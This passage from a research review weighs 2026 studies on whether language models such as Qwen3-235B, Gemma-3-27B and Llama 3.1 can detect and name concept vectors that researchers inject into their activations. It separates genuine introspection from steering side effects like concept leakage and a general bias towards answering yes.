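In the third experiment, run only on Qwen3-235B, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the researcher's question, so the vector no longer acted directly on the words of the reply. They counted mentions of the target word by string matching instead of relying on the judge. For injections at layers 50 to 90, mentions fell significantly, while detection changed little. String matching also counts accidental mentions, such as when the model denies an injection and then talks about the ocean, so part of the fall may be due to fewer accidental mentions.

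At layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection made no significant difference to mentions. This complicates the argument, because detection is most credible in the early layers. Lederman and Mahowald also asked the injected model whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers it answered yes about as often as when asked about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. The two rates differed most at roughly layers 20 to 45. The clearest separation of naming from detection therefore comes mostly from layers where the claims of detection are doubtful.

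In the fourth experiment, at layers 20 to 35, correct names came later in the reply than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model gives its default guess unless continued steering overcomes it. But the model would also name the concept late if it were slowly working out the content of a real internal signal.

The delay can also depend on the grading rule. If a reply mentions crust and yeast before "bread", a search for the target word finds the name later than a judge that accepts related concepts would. Lederman and Mahowald partly address this by using a judge that reads partial replies and accepts related concepts. On 2,915 coherent replies at layer 35, they found the same order, with detection first, then wrong names, then right ones.

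### Separate mechanisms for detection and naming

Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also separate detection from naming, but they do so by changing activity inside Gemma-3-27B. Detection was most frequent for injections in the middle layers, while forced identification kept rising as the injections moved towards the late layers.

The researchers traced detection to two groups of features, which are components of the model's activity that respond to particular patterns. "Gate" features promote the answer "no". "Evidence carriers" in earlier layers respond to the injected vector and suppress the gates, which allows the model to report a detection. When the researchers reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, while forced identification fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

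The judge for forced identification accepted closely related concepts, so false accepts could be hiding a larger fall. The correction formula from the previous section shows how many there would have to be. Suppose the judge accepts the same share f of wrong names before and after the change. The true rate of forced identification then falls in the same proportion as detection only if

(0.462 − f)/(0.577 − f) = 0.101/0.395

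which gives f ≈ 0.42. The judge would have to accept about 42% of wrong names. Even a lenient judge is unlikely to do that, so this separation doesn't depend much on the grading rule.

Detection and naming are still related. Gemma-3-27B named the concept correctly in 46.9% of detections for concepts it rarely detected, and in 66.1% for concepts it detected at least 90% of the time. A stricter judge might lower both figures, but default guesses could not produce rates this high across 500 concepts, so the names must depend on the injected vector, whether through introspection or steering.

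Detection also depends partly on the concept's content. Some evidence carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms for "granite" and astronomical terms for "constellations", while others respond to general features of text, such as interjections. Both kinds suppress the same gates, which push the model towards answering "no". This push does not identify the concept, but some of the evidence that suppresses the gates is specific to it.

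Detection rates vary between concepts, from 100% for "garlic" to 0% for "silk". This does not refute the content-agnostic hypothesis. Lederman and Mahowald's claim is about whether the model can identify the injected concept, and a model could fail to do so even if some concepts are much easier to detect than others.

### The case for access to content

The numbered-list experiment in *Latent Introspection* suggests that models have access to content, because the model's choices depended on the injected concept even though the vector was no longer active.

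The researchers also compared detection with identification across 24 prompts. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, prompts that made detection more sensitive also tended to improve identification (r = 0.68, p = 0.007), which suggests that the two rely on a common ability. However, the correlations in two larger models were only 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was significant. Even in the smaller model, the prompt under which the model's choices carried the most information about the concept was one where detection was at chance.

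Lederman and Mahowald reply that the experiment shows only that the effects of steering persist. When a model reads a message, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later text. An injection during the opening message changes those stored results, and the changes remain after the researcher removes the vector. A trace of "love" could make the option "love" fit better without the model recognising that it had a thought about love.

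*Latent Introspection* accepts this limit in its revised version. It claims that the model can report which concept was injected, but not that the model monitors its own states. This disagreement doesn't depend on a grader, because the model answers with a number from a list.

### Why a correct name may be a by-product of steering

Suppose a model writes "I detect an injected thought about oceans" after an "oceans" injection. It could have produced the name in two ways:

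- The model registered that it had a thought about oceans and reported it.
- The model had already written "an injected thought about", and the vector made "oceans" the most likely next word.

A model might name the injected concept because it detected the concept through introspection, or because the injection made that word a more likely output. The reply is the same either way, so even a perfect grader would mark it correct. Stricter matching, a better judge or a larger set of decoys wouldn't help, because the grader can establish only that the name matches the injected concept.

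Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that an intervention can cause an accurate report of an internal state by a route that doesn't depend on the state itself. *Introspection or entropy* calls this problem "concept leakage" when it occurs in injection experiments. It compares a model with concept leakage to a crude autocomplete program in which someone has raised the probability of "bunnies". The program may complete "I am thinking about" with "bunnies", but nobody would call this introspection. Lindsey's definition excludes such cases because it requires the model to represent the fact that it has the thought, not just to translate an impulse to say a word into language.

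A comparison by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gives some evidence against a simple form of leakage, in which steering alone produces the target word whatever the question. With the same injection, Gemma-3-27B produced the target word far more often when asked about an injected thought than when asked for the first word that came to mind. But the two prompts call for different kinds of answer, and a request for any word may favour a default guess. Leakage could still explain many of the names given after "the thought is about".

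*Introspection or entropy* includes a concept in the question, so the model doesn't have to name one. A model that could read the content of the injection should say yes more often when the concept in the question matches the injected one, but none of the 14 models did so significantly. This is evidence against access to content, and it doesn't depend on a grader's interpretation of a name. However, the test covered seven depths and five strengths in each model, so averaging over all of them could hide an ability that appears in only a few settings.

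### Doubts about detection itself

Morris and Plunkett consider detection a much better test than naming. A "bread" vector makes the model more likely to say "bread", but it has no obvious connection to the claim that someone has injected a thought. Several 2026 studies question whether detection is such a clean test.

An injection can push a model towards answering "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the scores it gave to "YES" and "NO". At one setting, an injection shifted the balance towards "YES" by 3.19 points when they asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 points when they asked factual questions whose answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 settings, the two shifts were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.999). A general bias towards "YES" can therefore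 explain this model's apparent detections without introspection.

Larger models may differ. Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias towards "yes" on factual questions, but a stronger bias on questions that resembled the main prompt. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen3-235B claimed in 29% of replies to feel that it had hands, and said in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the detection rate at those settings, so they conclude that some introspection remains. They have withdrawn an earlier claim that the evidence favoured direct access over inference, after finding that a longer prompt also reduced detection when the question was about the model itself.

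*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that some models detect injections and asks what they are detecting. The researchers added trials in which they injected nothing but included text telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. When the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often chose "injection" on these trials. That is partly understandable, because the prompt had made the situation unusual and the models had no option for saying so. When the researchers added an option for manipulation through the text, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection.

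These results suggest that the models detect something unusual in general rather than an injection in particular. Because the answer options are fixed, neither the results nor this criticism depends on how a grader treats near misses. Lederman and Mahowald make a different criticism, that models that detect an injection don't know its content.

### Asking for the position instead of the name

Another way to avoid the problem of steered names is to ask the model where the injection was, because a "bread" vector has no particular tendency to produce the number 6.

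Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences and injected a vector into one of them. At the best setting, the model picked the right sentence 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it identified the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They moved the injection through all ten positions and swapped the two strengths, so a preference for one position can't explain the results, and neither can a general push towards "yes". Both abilities appeared only for injections in early layers.

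*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* allowed ten single tokens or "none" as answers. A program read the highest-scoring allowed answer before the model wrote any text, so the model couldn't use its own reply as a clue. The researchers labelled the positions with digits, letters or number words, in normal or shuffled order. The table gives averages over these six versions.

| Model | Right position after an injection | Answers "none" without an injection |
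|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Random vectors of the same length gave accuracy below chance, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the results. Accuracy was also low when the researchers wrote the concept word into the text instead of injecting it. However, they tested each model only on concepts from the 300 it had done best on in earlier trials, so the figures would probably be lower for randomly chosen words.

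The researchers found a division inside these models that resembles the one in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. One group of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) affected whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select which position. The researchers then gave the first group activity from an injection at one position and the later heads activity from an injection at another. The model reported the position that matched the later heads' activity in about 38 to 40% of trials, and the one that matched the first group's in 3 to 5%. Detection and location are therefore partly separate too, and this finding doesn't rely on a judge.

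Position tasks can't show whether a model knows what was injected, because it could locate a disturbance without knowing which concept caused it. A researcher could test both abilities at once by injecting "bread" at one position and "trumpets" at another, then asking for the position of the bread. The model would need information about the content, but its answer would still be a number. Lederman and Mahowald's objection would still apply, since the model might pick the token whose altered activity best matches the word "bread" in the question.
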